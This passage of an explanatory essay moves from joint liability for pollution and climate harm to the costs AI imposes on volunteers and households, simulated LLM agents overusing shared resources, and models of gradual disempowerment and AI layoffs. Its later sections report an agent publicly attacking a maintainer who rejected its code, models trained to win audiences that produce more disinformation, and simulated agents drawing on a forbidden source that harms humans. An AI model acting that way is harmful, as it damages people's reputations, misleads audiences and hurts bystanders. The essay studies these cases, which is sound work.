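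The court split four to three. The dissenting judges objected that a company could have to pay a woman whom it had very probably never harmed, and that nobody knew what "substantial" meant. The court later addressed some of these objections. In 1985 it ruled that one company's 10 percent of the market was not a substantial share, and in 1988 that no company owes more than its market share of the damages. A woman who sues the makers of 90 percent of the drug can therefore collect at most 90 percent of her loss.

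Dividing liability by market share gives companies a weaker incentive to make their products safer. If pills cause 1,000 injuries and a company with 40 percent of sales halves the danger of its own, it prevents 200 injuries. It still pays for 40 percent of the remaining 800, so its liability falls by only 80 injuries. A company with 1 percent of the market would save only 1 percent of the cost of the injuries it prevented. The rule makes sense for drugs made to one formula, where the makers hardly differ in safety. Most American courts have refused to apply it to products that vary in danger, such as asbestos.

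### Toxic waste sites

Superfund, a 1980 law, is the most far-reaching American version of joint liability. Under it, the government cleans up toxic sites and bills those responsible. EPA's *Superfund Liability* describes the liability as joint and several, strict (a company can't plead that it was careful), and retroactive (it covers waste from before 1980). According to the EPA, the government need only find waste of the same type as a company's at a site with a leak or the threat of one, and doesn't have to show that the company's own waste leaked.

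Courts decided when one company owes the whole bill, because the text of the law did not settle it. *United States v. Chem-Dyne Corp* involved 24 companies that had allegedly produced or hauled the waste at one site. Rubin (1983) held that ordinary common-law principles applied, so a company owes the whole bill if the harm is indivisible. Other courts followed him.

Some companies therefore pay for others. If six of the ten river mills went bankrupt, the remaining four would each owe 75 of a 300 loss, although each had caused only 30 of it. In a 1989 ruling published by Justia, an appeals court accepted that defendants may often pay more than their share, reasoning that Congress wanted those proven partly to blame to bear the cost of the uncertainty. InforMEA's *Order Granting Motions re Divisibility and Apportionment* (2012) adds that under the rule, solvent polluters rather than the government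 bear the risk that others can't pay.

In 2009 the US Supreme Court made it easier for one of several responsible parties to avoid paying the whole bill. A chemical distributor in Arvin, California, had spilled pesticides for 28 years and then become insolvent. By 1998 the state and federal governments had spent more than $8 million on the site. Two railway companies had leased the distributor part of its land. According to the opinion, as published by FindLaw, the trial judge calculated the railways' share by multiplying three figures. Their plot was 19 percent of the site, the distributor had leased it for 45 percent of its time in business, and the chemicals that were a significant problem there accounted for about two thirds of the site's contamination. The result was about 6 percent, which he raised to 9 percent to allow for error.

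The appeals court had rejected the railways' 9 percent share as too crude and made them liable for the full cost, but the Supreme Court accepted it. The Supreme Court also ruled that Shell was not liable, because it had not intended the spills, although it had sold the distributor some of the pesticides and knew that deliveries often leaked. The distributor was insolvent, so taxpayers were left with most of the cost. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the only dissenter, argued that Shell should be liable because Superfund was meant to spare taxpayers such costs.

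### Charging everyone for the total

Courts have to reconstruct each firm's share of the harm after the damage is done. In *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control* (1988), the economist Kathleen Segerson proposed a charge that doesn't depend on shares. It was meant for pollution such as fertiliser washing off many farms into one lake, where a regulator can measure the pollution in the lake but not the runoff from each farm. Under this ambient charge, every polluter pays according to the total pollution measured, whoever caused it.

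The ten river mills have treatment costs that run from 4 to 40, and each batch in the river does harm of 30. The regulator measures the river downstream and sees only how many batches are in it. The obvious way to charge the mills is to split the cost of the total harm equally among them. The table compares that with two versions of the ambient charge.

| What each mill pays | Saved by treating one batch | Mills that treat | Harm that remains | Total paid by the ten mills |
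|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the harm | 3 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| 30 for every batch in the river | 30 | 7 | 90 | 900 |
| 30 for every batch above three | 30 | 7 | 90 | 0 |

Dividing the damages equally fails because an owner who treats her waste saves only 3, a tenth of the 30 in harm she prevents, and even the cheapest treatment costs 4. If every mill pays the full 30 for each untreated batch, the same seven mills treat their waste as under a Pigouvian tax, whatever the others do, without the regulator ever learning which seven they are.

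The drawback is that the mills together pay ten times the harm. Bengt Holmström proved in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that if only the total harm is visible and the group's payments must always add up to it, no way of dividing them gives every member the right incentive. A court therefore can't give every mill the right incentive, because it lets the victims collect their loss only once.

Segerson addressed this by measuring the charge from a target, as in the last row. Each mill pays nothing when the river holds three batches, pays when it holds more, and receives money when it holds fewer, so the effects of changes in the weather even out over time.

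The payments for beating the target give the owners a reason to collude. If all ten agreed to treat everything, each would receive 90. Together they would collect 900 and spend 108 on treating the last three batches, which would do only 90 of harm if left untreated. In a laboratory version of the scheme, Gregory Poe, Segerson and colleagues (2004) found that players who could talk to one another cut pollution below the efficient level. Unusually for collusion, this helps bystanders, but taxpayers would pay far more for the cleaner river than it is worth to the households.

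Replacing the charge with a flat fine whenever the river holds more than three batches would stop the collusion, but owners could again argue that their own waste makes no difference. If the other nine mills dump, an owner who treats her waste still pays the fine, because the river holds nine batches.

The charge can also be unfair. If a neighbour's equipment breaks down and four batches reach the river, a mill that has treated all its own waste still owes 30. A wet year that washes more fertiliser off the land costs every farmer money, even the careful ones. The charge works only if farmers believe that their own field affects the pollution reading, which is hard to see when there are hundreds of others.

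Governments have rarely tried the idea, though Florida has come close since the 1990s. It judges the farms south of Lake Okeechobee by the phosphorus in the water leaving the whole area, which must stay at least 25 percent below its earlier level. When the farms did better than that, the state gave them credits against a per-acre tax. They have met the target in most years, often by a wide margin. But the state also requires each farm to follow practices that reduce runoff, so the group target can't explain all of the reduction.

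### A Peruvian farmer and a German power company

Climate damage has more contributors than the pollution of any river, and each can say that its share is tiny. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, owns a house in the Peruvian city of Huaraz, below a lake that melting glaciers have swollen. In 2015 he sued the German power company RWE, which by his lawyers' estimate had produced 0.47 percent of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions. He asked RWE to pay the same share of the cost of flood protection, which came to about 17,000 euros.

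The Higher Regional Court in Hamm dismissed the Peruvian farmer's claim against RWE in May 2025. Its experts put the chance of a flood reaching his house within the next 30 years at about 1 percent, which the judges thought too low for the claim to succeed. But they held that German property law could in principle make a large emitter pay its share of the cost of preventing such damage, even if the property was on another continent and the emitter's power stations had permits. The court allowed no further appeal, so the dismissal is final. The ruling on liability does not bind other courts, but later claimants can cite it. Pakistani farmers who lost crops in the 2022 floods announced a similar claim against RWE and the cement maker Heidelberg Materials later in 2025.

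### Tying damage to named producers

RWE's 0.47 percent is a share of emissions, and a victim claiming for a particular loss must also connect those emissions to it. In *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (2025), Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin ran a climate model with and without one producer's emissions to estimate how much extreme heat they added, then used past data on heat and economic growth to estimate the monetary loss. They estimated that emissions traceable to Chevron's products very likely cost the world between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion from 1991 to 2020, through extreme heat alone. The wide range reflects the uncertainty in converting heat into monetary losses.

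Yann Quilcaille and colleagues (2025) studied 213 heatwaves and 180 producers of fossil fuels and cement. Even the smallest producer's emissions were enough to make possible 16 heatwaves that would have been virtually impossible in a preindustrial climate. This is strong evidence against the claim that one firm's share of emissions makes no physical difference.

A company can still reply that others would have sold the oil if it had not. In the Cournot market with five firms, each makes 16.7 units and does 667 of harm. If one firm had never existed, the other four would have sold more, so total output would have been 80 instead of 83.3 and the harm only 133 lower. By that measure, each firm caused a fifth of the harm its own product did. All five firms could make the same argument, and together they would be responsible for only 667 of the 3,333 total harm. Courts that followed Bartlett's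 reasoning about the wheelbarrows would instead ask what each firm put into the air, and the firms' shares would then add up to the whole harm.

It is also not obvious that a petrol producer should pay for smoke from its customers' cars, since the drivers chose to burn the petrol and benefited from it. Charging producers is practical mainly because there are few of them.

### State laws that bill oil companies

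Vermont and New York passed laws in 2024, modelled on Superfund, instead of waiting for the courts. The laws charge each company that extracted or refined fossil fuels responsible for more than a billion tonnes of emissions over recent decades. The states don't have to prove fault, and each company pays in proportion to its emissions, as the DES makers paid in proportion to their sales. New York set its total at $75 billion over 25 years, so a company with 10 percent of the covered emissions would owe $300 million a year.

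A bill for past emissions doesn't make the next tonne more expensive. Like the fixed yearly fee in the Cournot market, it gives a company no reason to sell less oil, so it shouldn't raise the price of petrol much. It shifts the cost of sea walls and storm drains from taxpayers to shareholders, and it discourages emissions only if companies expect to be billed later for what they emit now.

The US Chamber of Commerce and the American Petroleum Institute sued Vermont in December 2024. West Virginia and 21 other states sued New York in February 2025, and the federal government sued both Vermont and New York that May. The challengers argue that federal law already governs emissions and that one state may not charge companies for what they did in other states. Vermont and New York answer that they are recovering their own costs, not limiting anyone's emissions.

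The challengers can cite a 2021 ruling by the federal appeals court that covers both states. The court held that federal law governs emissions that cross borders, and threw out New York City's suit against five oil companies. Colorado's supreme court took a different view in May 2025 and let the city and county of Boulder continue suing Exxon Mobil and Suncor under state law. The companies asked the US Supreme Court to overturn that decision, and a ruling in their favour would probably weaken the Vermont and New York laws too.

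## Costs that AI developers and AI agents already shift onto people

AI companies compete for training data and computing power, and people who aren't their customers pay part of the cost. Volunteer-run websites pay for traffic from programs that copy their pages, and households pay more for electricity where data centres have raised demand. These costs result from decisions by the companies' managers. AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps by acting on software, markets or people, also impose costs in real-world use. Most of the controlled evidence about agents, however, comes from simulations, in which they mainly harm one another.

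### Crawlers on volunteer-run sites

A crawler is a program that visits web pages and copies them. Site owners have long put up with search engines' crawlers because search results send readers back. AI companies use crawlers to collect text and images for training, but a chatbot that uses Wikipedia to answer a question may not send the reader there.

Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) report in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that the bandwidth used to download images and video from Wikipedia and its sister sites had grown by 50 percent since January 2024, mostly because of programs that collect images for AI models. The non-profit Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the sites, keeps copies of popular pages in data centres close to its readers and has to fetch the others from a core data centre, which costs more. People tend to read the same popular pages, while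 crawlers read everything. Bots made up about 35 percent of pageviews but at least 65 percent of the most expensive traffic, so a bot's pageview was roughly three and a half times as likely as a person's to be an expensive one.

The extra load also leaves less room for surges in human traffic. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people played a long video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. Some of the Foundation's connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some readers.

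Smaller sites have less capacity to spare. Read the Docs, which hosts software manuals, reported in 2024 that a single crawler downloaded 73 terabytes in a month and cost it more than $5,000 in bandwidth. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that crawlers competing for training data have accidentally knocked small code-hosting sites offline. A company that slowed its crawler would get its data later and reduce the site's traffic only by its own share. The river mills were in a similar position, except that crawlers also lose access when a site goes offline.

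The Foundation may have made its problem worse. A Wikipedia editor, commenting on Mueller and colleagues' article, pointed out that the Foundation had offered no bulk download of its images for over a decade, so a company that wanted them all had no considerate way to get them. Mueller replied that bots also scrape material the Foundation offers in bulk, because their operators prefer one tool that works on every site. Her reply is convincing for text but doesn't address the complaint about images. The Foundation hasn't said who runs the bots, as Heise's *AI scrapers strain Wikipedia* noted, so its figures show the total load but not any company's share.

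In 2025, after improving its detection of bots that pose as people, the Foundation found that human pageviews were about 8 percent lower than in the same months of 2024. It attributed the decline to search engines answering questions directly, often with Wikipedia's own text, and to people looking for information on social media (FlowingData 2025, reproducing a report from the news site 404 Media). This explanation is plausible given the timing, but the Foundation didn't measure how much each cause contributed. Fewer readers would mean fewer donors and editors, even if every crawler followed the site's rules.

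In April 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation (2026) still described the growth in bot traffic as unprecedented. Its goals for 2026–27 are to halve the time its engineers spend fighting scrapers and to move more commercial bots to its paid service (Datta, 2026, *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan*). Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have already agreed to pay for access (Khattar and Kostakis, 2026, *Mining the commons*). Few volunteer projects have anything like Wikipedia's bargaining power. Many small sites instead make every visitor's browser solve a puzzle before a page loads, which delays human readers too.

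### Data centres and household power bills

PJM runs the power grid for about 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C. It holds auctions in which power stations promise to be available in a future year, and it pays every station it accepts in an area the same price. Extra demand from data centres therefore also raises the price of capacity for households. The price in most of the region rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for 2024–25 to $269.92 for 2025–26, and it reached a cap of about $330 in each of the next two auctions. A household that draws 2 kilowatts at the grid's busiest hours would account for about $1.70 a month in capacity costs at the 2024–25 price and $16 at the 2025–26 price.

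Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, recalculated the three capacity auctions held between July 2024 and December 2025 without existing or planned data centres. It attributed $23.1 billion of the $47.2 billion total, or 49 percent, to data centres. That total covers only capacity charges, while electricity bills also include fuel and power lines. The Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that the first of these auctions was expected to add $18 a month to the average household bill in western Maryland and $16 in Ohio.

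The monitor's calculation removes the data centres' demand but keeps the supply of power stations the same. Without the data centres, some owners might have closed old plants, and prices would then have fallen by less than calculated. PJM had also reduced the supply it counted by rating gas plants as less reliable, and its slow approvals had kept new plants waiting to connect. Some of the demand came from forecasts, so households are paying for data centres that may never open. Data centres also run services other than AI, such as film streaming and company payrolls, so AI accounts for only part of the $23.1 billion.

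Data-centre operators reply that they pay for the costs they create, and some evidence supports them. A research body of Virginia's legislature found in 2024 that the state's data centres were covering the cost of serving them, though it expected further growth to raise everyone's costs. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that states where demand had grown since 2019 tended to have smaller price rises, because more customers shared the cost of the wires. That effect depends on the grid having spare generating capacity, and PJM's recent auctions suggest that its grid is running short.

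In January 2026 Microsoft said it would ask utilities to charge it enough to cover the cost of its data centres. In February Anthropic promised to cover the electricity price increases its data centres cause for other customers. In March seven companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House pledge to pay for the power stations and grid upgrades they need. Paying for a new power line doesn't lower an auction price that extra demand has already raised, but a new power station would help if it opened before the data centre did.

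Each operator pays the higher price too, but only on its own electricity. It ignores what its demand costs other buyers, much as a Cournot seller ignores what its output costs other sellers. The harm to households is pecuniary, since the extra money they pay goes to the owners of power stations. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI companies also leave the public and future generations to bear environmental damage from their operations, and that this damage is hard to price because it is diffuse. The cost of capacity is easier to estimate because PJM publishes the result of every auction.

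### Machine-written reports, code and survey answers

Anyone may use and change open-source software, and strangers send in fixes and bug reports. Volunteers called maintainers check them. A chatbot can write a plausible bug report in seconds, but a maintainer may need an hour to find out that it is wrong.

Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a program that billions of devices use to move data over the internet. The project used to pay rewards for reports of real security flaws. In July 2025 he wrote that about a fifth of that year's reports were machine-written nonsense and that only about 5 percent of all reports had described a real flaw, down from above 15 percent in earlier years. Each report occupied three or four people for half an hour or more. At the low end, that is 30 person-hours of work for every real flaw, compared with 10 or fewer before.

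Sending a doubtful report took little effort and might win a reward, so it was worthwhile for the sender whatever other people did. One false report is a nuisance, but many of them together do damage. Curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026, which removed the incentive to send doubtful reports but also ended payment to careful researchers. By the spring, Stenberg said the nonsense had largely stopped, but accurate reports that people had produced with AI were arriving faster than before. Curl's users benefit from those reports, while volunteers still have to check them and fix the flaws.

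Most of these senders were people with a chatbot, and nobody has counted how many reports came from agents acting alone. In the clearest published case of an agent imposing such a burden, from February 2026, an agent proposed a change to Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. A volunteer, Scott Shambaugh, closed the request because the project wanted a human to be responsible for each contribution. The agent then researched him and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice. Its owner later came forward anonymously and claimed to have given it little direction. A single incident can't show how common such behaviour is, but it shows that an agent's conduct can damage a volunteer's reputation as well as take up his time.

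Some projects have responded by refusing code from outsiders. In January 2026 the makers of tldraw, a drawing tool, began automatically closing all outside code contributions. In February GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, let projects switch off such contributions. These rules also exclude human newcomers who never sent anything careless.

Researchers who pay people to answer online surveys face the same problem, because participants can have AI agents answer for them. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) gives costs for these agents ranging from 4 cents a run with one of Google's cheaper models to $1.81 with a commercial agent service. Prolific, the recruitment site used for that study's 3,242 human participants, requires researchers to pay at least $8 an hour, so a ten-minute survey pays at least $1.33. Someone who sends a 4-cent agent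 keeps nearly all of that payment, while the researcher gets data about a machine. This gives people a reason to use agents, but the cost figures don't measure how many have done so.

In all these cases the senders acted separately. The agents that attacked the AI-model site Hugging Face in July 2026 messaged one another, so that attack is not an example of uncoordinated harm.

### Simulated agents that share a resource

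Simulations let researchers vary one thing at a time, which they can't do with Wikipedia's traffic. Most of them build on GovSim, from *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), in which five copies of the same language model share a resource. In the fishing version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, then see what everyone took and can talk about it. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock is gone for good. Starting from a full lake, the five agents can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If each takes 15, the remaining 25 tons grow back only to 50, and the sustainable catch falls to 5 tons each.

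Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models in this fishery and in two versions with the same arithmetic, a pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going for the full 12 months in 53.3 percent of runs. Claude 3 Opus managed 46.7 percent, and most of the smaller models destroyed the resource in the first month. Groups overused the resource less when they could talk, and lasted longer when the prompt told them to consider what would happen if everyone did the same. When the researchers added a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit, GPT-4o's survival rate fell to 33.3 percent.

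Like the lake mills, the five factories in GovSim's river version all need the water that their waste spoils, and no households live downstream. A group that ruins the river harms its own members, and GovSim has no measure of harm to anyone else.

Newer models have done better. In *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025), groups of four GPT-5-mini or GPT-4.1-mini agents kept the resource going for all 12 rounds without once taking too much. The researchers then gave one of the four a plan for exploiting the others, such as making false promises or grabbing early. With such a member, GPT-5-mini groups lasted 6 rounds on average and GPT-4.1-mini groups lasted about 5. Because the researchers supplied the plan, the experiment measures how much damage one such agent can do, not how often one would appear unprompted.

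In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of a model each ran a home with solar power and shared a battery-like reserve, which refilled fastest when it was half full. The researchers told each agent to keep its own electricity service going and warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve's capacity for everyone. The agents couldn't communicate or see what the others had taken. Together they needed 11 kilowatt-hours a night from the reserve, and the researchers varied how fast it refilled.

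When the reserve could replace at least 11 kilowatt-hours a round, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 all kept it healthy. When it could replace at most 9.17, they emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. Each agent could have covered the gap of about 1.8 kilowatt-hours by switching off less than 5 percent of its night-time use. They had to buy electricity from the grid, at least 93 percent of it in the second half of the run, so they paid for their own earlier demand.

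Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated that purely selfish users would have preserved the reserve if they valued the next round at 95 percent of the present one, but would have drained it about as badly as the models did if they valued it at 90 percent. The models' failure was therefore closer to short-sightedness than to greed. Setting the models to reason at greater length cut Gemini's average shortfall by more than three quarters but did not improve the results of GPT or Grok.

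If the failure is short-sightedness, more capable agents may overcome it, as the newer models did in GovSim. The river mills' problem would remain, because even a mill owner who plans perfectly would still dump waste. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* offers some evidence on whether greater capability helps. Each model wrote a strategy in advance, and hundreds of anonymous agents then followed these strategies in games where private gain conflicts with the common good. When the instructions put individual gain first, newer models tended to produce worse results for the group than older ones. These games also measured only how the players affected one another.

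### Agents that respond alike

AI agents could cause correlated harm without communicating, because many of them run on the same few models. In Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, 50 copies of GPT-5.4-mini chose between two identical roads every day for 60 days. Each road takes 20 minutes when empty and 100 when everyone uses it, so every trip takes 60 minutes if the agents split evenly.

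The agents' average trip took 64 minutes when a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before. Ezaki and colleagues then added one sentence, warning that many drivers were expected to see the message and switch. About 96 percent of the agents then stayed on the crowded road to avoid a rush that didn't happen, and the average trip took 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, any of the 47 could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone, so this was not a Nash equilibrium. The agents were all making the same mistake at once, whereas each owner who dumps in the river gains by doing what the others do.

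The effect varied between models, with the warning adding about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.4-mini did better when it reasoned before choosing, with trips of 70 to 75 minutes, but the newer GPT-6 Luna, which reasons by default, crowded one road even without the warning. Every prompt also told the agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to try to outguess one another.

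Twelve groups of 20 human players, who earned more for shorter trips, averaged about 62 minutes with or without the warning. Some people habitually followed the warning and others went against it, so their choices balanced out. Ezaki and colleagues then mixed people and agents. With 5 agents among 20 players, people and agents both averaged about 61 minutes. With 15 agents, the people learned to take the empty road and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80.

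In this experiment, the agents bore the cost and the people beside them gained. Outside the laboratory, an agent stuck in traffic would have a passenger, so the people who delegated the choice would lose. The experiment had no bystanders, such as residents along the crowded road. It does show that a population of agents can respond in the same way without any agreement, which would matter more if that response harmed outsiders.

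### Simulations with someone else to harm

A few experiments include people whom the agents could harm. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained the small language models Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, statements for election candidates, and social media posts based on news articles. For each item, 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, compared two versions and picked one. El and Zou trained the models on the winning versions. In a second method, they also trained the models to predict what the audience thought of each version. GPT-4o then judged how often the texts were misleading or harmful.

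Harmful content rose in nine of ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The best-known result is a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts with the second method, from 1.7 percent of posts to 4.8 percent. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell from 7.8 percent to 5.5 percent. Misleading sales pitches stayed rare, at 2.6 percent or less for both models. Disinformation in election statements rose from 5.7 percent to about 7 percent for Qwen and from 5.1 percent to 6.4 percent for Llama.

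The link between winning and deceiving is weaker than El and Zou's summary suggests. They pair Llama's 6.3 percent gain in sales under the first training method with its 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing under the second. Under the first method, its deception rose by 5.7 percent. Qwen's misleading pitches increased most, by 57 percent, under the method that gave it almost no advantage in sales. Part of the increase may therefore come from the training rather than from any reward for deceiving. Real people chose the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, but El and Zou didn't test whether people preferred the misleading ones.

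A buyer who believes a false sales pitch is a customer rather than a third party. The closest equivalent to third parties in this experiment would be people affected by an election or a false rumour who hadn't read the posts, but the simulation ends before anything happens to them.

In *Survival at Any Cost* (2025), four copies of one model play a game in which they need power to survive. They can share a common supply fairly, transfer power to one another, or draw on a forbidden source, which harms humans who have no way to respond. Of the eleven models tested, some left the forbidden source alone and others used it freely. Scarcity made violations more frequent for many of the models.

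The differences between models suggest that training can make an agent refuse to profit by harming others, whereas the river example assumes that a mill owner won't refuse. But every agent's rules in the game stated that the source was off limits and that using it hurt people. An agent that sends a bug report or loads a web page seldom gets such a warning, and its instructions don't mention the volunteer who bears the burden.

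## Where the comparison between polluting firms and AI agents holds and where it fails

The costs AI already imposes on volunteers and households are modest, but some researchers expect the same mechanism to do far more damage once AI systems run much of the economy.

### Harm without an alliance

Competition among AI systems with different goals is weak protection for people, even if it keeps the systems from uniting against them. In the river example, the mills compete for the same buyers, but no mill gains by protecting the households from another mill's waste. Likewise, an AI system that profits by passing a cost to people needs no help from other systems, as long as they have no reason to stop it. Systems with opposed goals could do great harm in total without exchanging any messages for an investigator to find.

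*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes the broadest version of this argument. It argues that people could lose control of their societies "without any coordinated power-seeking" by machines. Economies and states serve people tolerably well today, partly because people steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because economies and states need people. Consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the United States, and wages have made up about 60 percent of national income for over a century. If AI did most of the work, income would no longer go mainly to workers, and people would lose influence as both employees and customers.

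Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies to replace people with AI. A company that kept people in charge of its decisions would lose business to faster rivals. Employers also pay taxes on wages and follow safety rules for human staff, but face few equivalents for AI. Firms and students would stop investing in skills they expected machines to take over, which would speed up the replacement.

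The result could be "relative disempowerment," in which people stay rich through shares or government payments but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In "absolute disempowerment," machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a similar scenario, in which automated companies trade mostly with one another and gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water.

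AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* gives the example of a company that switches to a safer but more expensive pesticide and loses sales to one that doesn't, leaving nobody better off. AI could help every company find pesticides that work better and do harm that is harder to trace. DuPont paid for its pollution only after a string of unlikely events, so making harm harder to trace could matter a great deal.

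AI Impacts also lists two objections. No known case of this kind of competition has threatened humanity's survival, and AI might make some of it less destructive, for instance by giving countries in an arms race better information about who is ahead. The lack of a precedent is a good reason to doubt predictions of extinction but a weaker reason to doubt serious harm, because acid rain and C8 contamination did not require a conspiracy.

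The basic mechanism carries over from polluting firms to AI, as the crawlers and the machine-written bug reports showed. The comparison is harder to judge when the harm is a lost job.

### A model of competitive layoffs

In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas ask why firms would replace their workers with AI even if they foresaw losing customers. Their model has N identical firms that sell to the same customers, many of whom work for one of the firms. Each firm chooses the share α of its tasks to hand to AI.

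A task costs w when a worker does it and c when AI does it, so automating it saves s = w − c. Displaced workers recover a fraction η of their lost pay from new jobs or transfers, and workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the firms' goods. Each automated task therefore removes ℓ = λ(1 − η)w from the firms' combined sales. The N firms share sales equally, so the one that automated the task loses only ℓ/N. Fitting AI into the work also adds a cost of kα to the next task automated, where α is the share of tasks already automated and k measures how quickly this cost grows.

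Each firm automates until the cost of automating a little more equals the gain, which gives an automated share of α = (s − ℓ/N)/k. If the firms maximized their joint profit, they would count all the lost sales instead of 1/N of them and choose α = (s − ℓ)/k. Both shares are limited to between zero and one.

Suppose there are seven firms, the wage is 1, AI costs 0.3 a task, workers spend half their income on these firms' goods, displaced workers recover 30 percent of their pay, and friction is 1. Automating a task saves a firm 0.7 and reduces the seven firms' combined sales by 0.35, but that firm loses only 0.05 of those sales. Each firm therefore automates 65 percent of its tasks, although automating 35 percent would maximize their joint profit. Automating 65 percent is a dominant strategy because a firm's best choice doesn't depend on what its rivals do.

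In the table, each firm has 100 tasks, and the number of firms varies. Each firm's gain is the change in its profit compared with no automation at all. Workers' income, which would be 100 per firm without automation, includes what displaced workers recover.

| Firms | Tasks each automates | Excess over joint best | Gain to each firm | Workers' income per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 0 | 6.1 | 75.5 |
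| 2 | 52.5 | 17.5 | 4.6 | 63.3 |
| 7 | 65 | 30 | 1.6 | 54.5 |
| 20 | 68.3 | 33.3 | 0.6 | 52.2 |
| Very many | 70 | 35 | 0 | 51 |

The excess automation grows with the number of firms because part of the harm from each firm's automation falls on its rivals. A single firm would bear all the lost sales and would automate only 35 tasks. With very many firms, competition eliminates the whole gain. Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that too much automation hurts owners as well as workers, much as the lake mills all suffer from their own waste.

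But workers lose 24.5 per firm even when there is only one firm, because the firm considers their lost pay only to the extent that it reduces its own sales. Suppose a government gives a loss to workers a quarter of the weight it gives a loss to owners. Each automated task costs workers 0.7, which the government counts as 0.175, so it would want each firm to automate 17.5 tasks instead of 35. That further cut of 17.5 tasks per firm is the same whether there is one firm or a thousand. This part of the harm resembles the river pollution, because a cartel of all the firms would ignore it too.

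### Which remedies work in the model

The seven firms could agree to automate only 35 tasks each. But if six kept the agreement and one went back to 65, that firm would gain 10.6 instead of 6.1. An agreement among some of the firms helps only a little. If four of them maximize their joint profit, they automate 50 tasks each while the other three stay at 65. Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that voluntary restraint would fail even if the firms could communicate freely.

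Their model covers a single period, though, so it leaves out threats about later years. The lake mills could enforce an agreement by threatening to return to dumping, and the same kind of threat could work between automating firms. A firm that breaks the agreement gains 4.5 this year and loses 4.5 in every later year, so owners do better by keeping the agreement if they value next year's money at more than half of this year's. Falk and Tsoukalas object that firms can't see how much their rivals have automated, and that threats can't undo an investment already made. This is convincing for thousands of small call centres, but less so for seven large companies that publish their staff numbers.

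Workers could also bargain for severance pay, which would make layoffs more expensive and preserve some of the workers' spending. But rival firms bear most of the lost sales, and they have no part in those negotiations.

In the model, a basic income adds the same amount to sales whatever a firm does, so each firm still automates 65 tasks. If the extra sales attract new firms, excess automation grows. A tax on profits also changes nothing, for the same reason that it left the Cournot firms' output unchanged. Giving workers shares in the profits helps slightly, reducing automation from 65 tasks to 61 if the firms hand over all their profits. No firm would share profits voluntarily, because only about 7 percent of what it gave away would come back to it as sales.

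Falk and Tsoukalas favour a Pigouvian tax on each automated task. In the example, the right rate is 0.3, the share of lost sales that falls on rivals. Automation then saves a firm 0.4 per task instead of 0.7, and each firm stops at 35 tasks. Each firm also pays 10.5 in tax, leaving it 4.4 worse off than if nobody had automated anything. Owners would therefore oppose the tax unless the government refunded it, even though it corrects a harm they do to one another. An equal refund to every firm restores the gain of 6.1 but gives displaced workers nothing. Falk and Tsoukalas think it more natural to spend the revenue on those workers. Retraining that raised their later pay would also lower the tax needed.

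The rate of 0.3 leaves out the workers' own losses. A government that gave those losses a quarter of the weight of owners' losses would need a rate of 0.475. With only one firm, that government would still charge 0.175, while a government concerned only with profits would charge nothing. If only one country taxed automation, the tax could also push automation abroad, as a carbon tax can with steel production.

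If AI produces more per task than a person, each firm also automates to take sales from its rivals. These gains cancel out when every firm does it, so the tax has to be higher. But the tax may not be needed forever. Suan Dusit University's *Paper Review* (2026), which summarizes the June 2026 version of the model, reports that the tax loses its purpose once AI does most work at a much lower cost. Firms and the government would then both want full automation, and a basic income funded from profits would become the main remedy. The example gives a similar result for owners. If friction fell from 1 to 0.3, seven rivals and a single firm would both automate everything, leaving no excess to tax.

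Falk and Tsoukalas's conclusion about basic income has drawn the most criticism. Scott Santens, who campaigns for a basic income, accepts in *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs* that the trap is real. But he points out that Falk and Tsoukalas treated a basic income as a constant, which guaranteed that it would have no effect on automation. They had warned that their result did not cover every design. Santens argues that a secure income lets people retrain, hold out for a better job or start a business, and so recover more of their lost pay.

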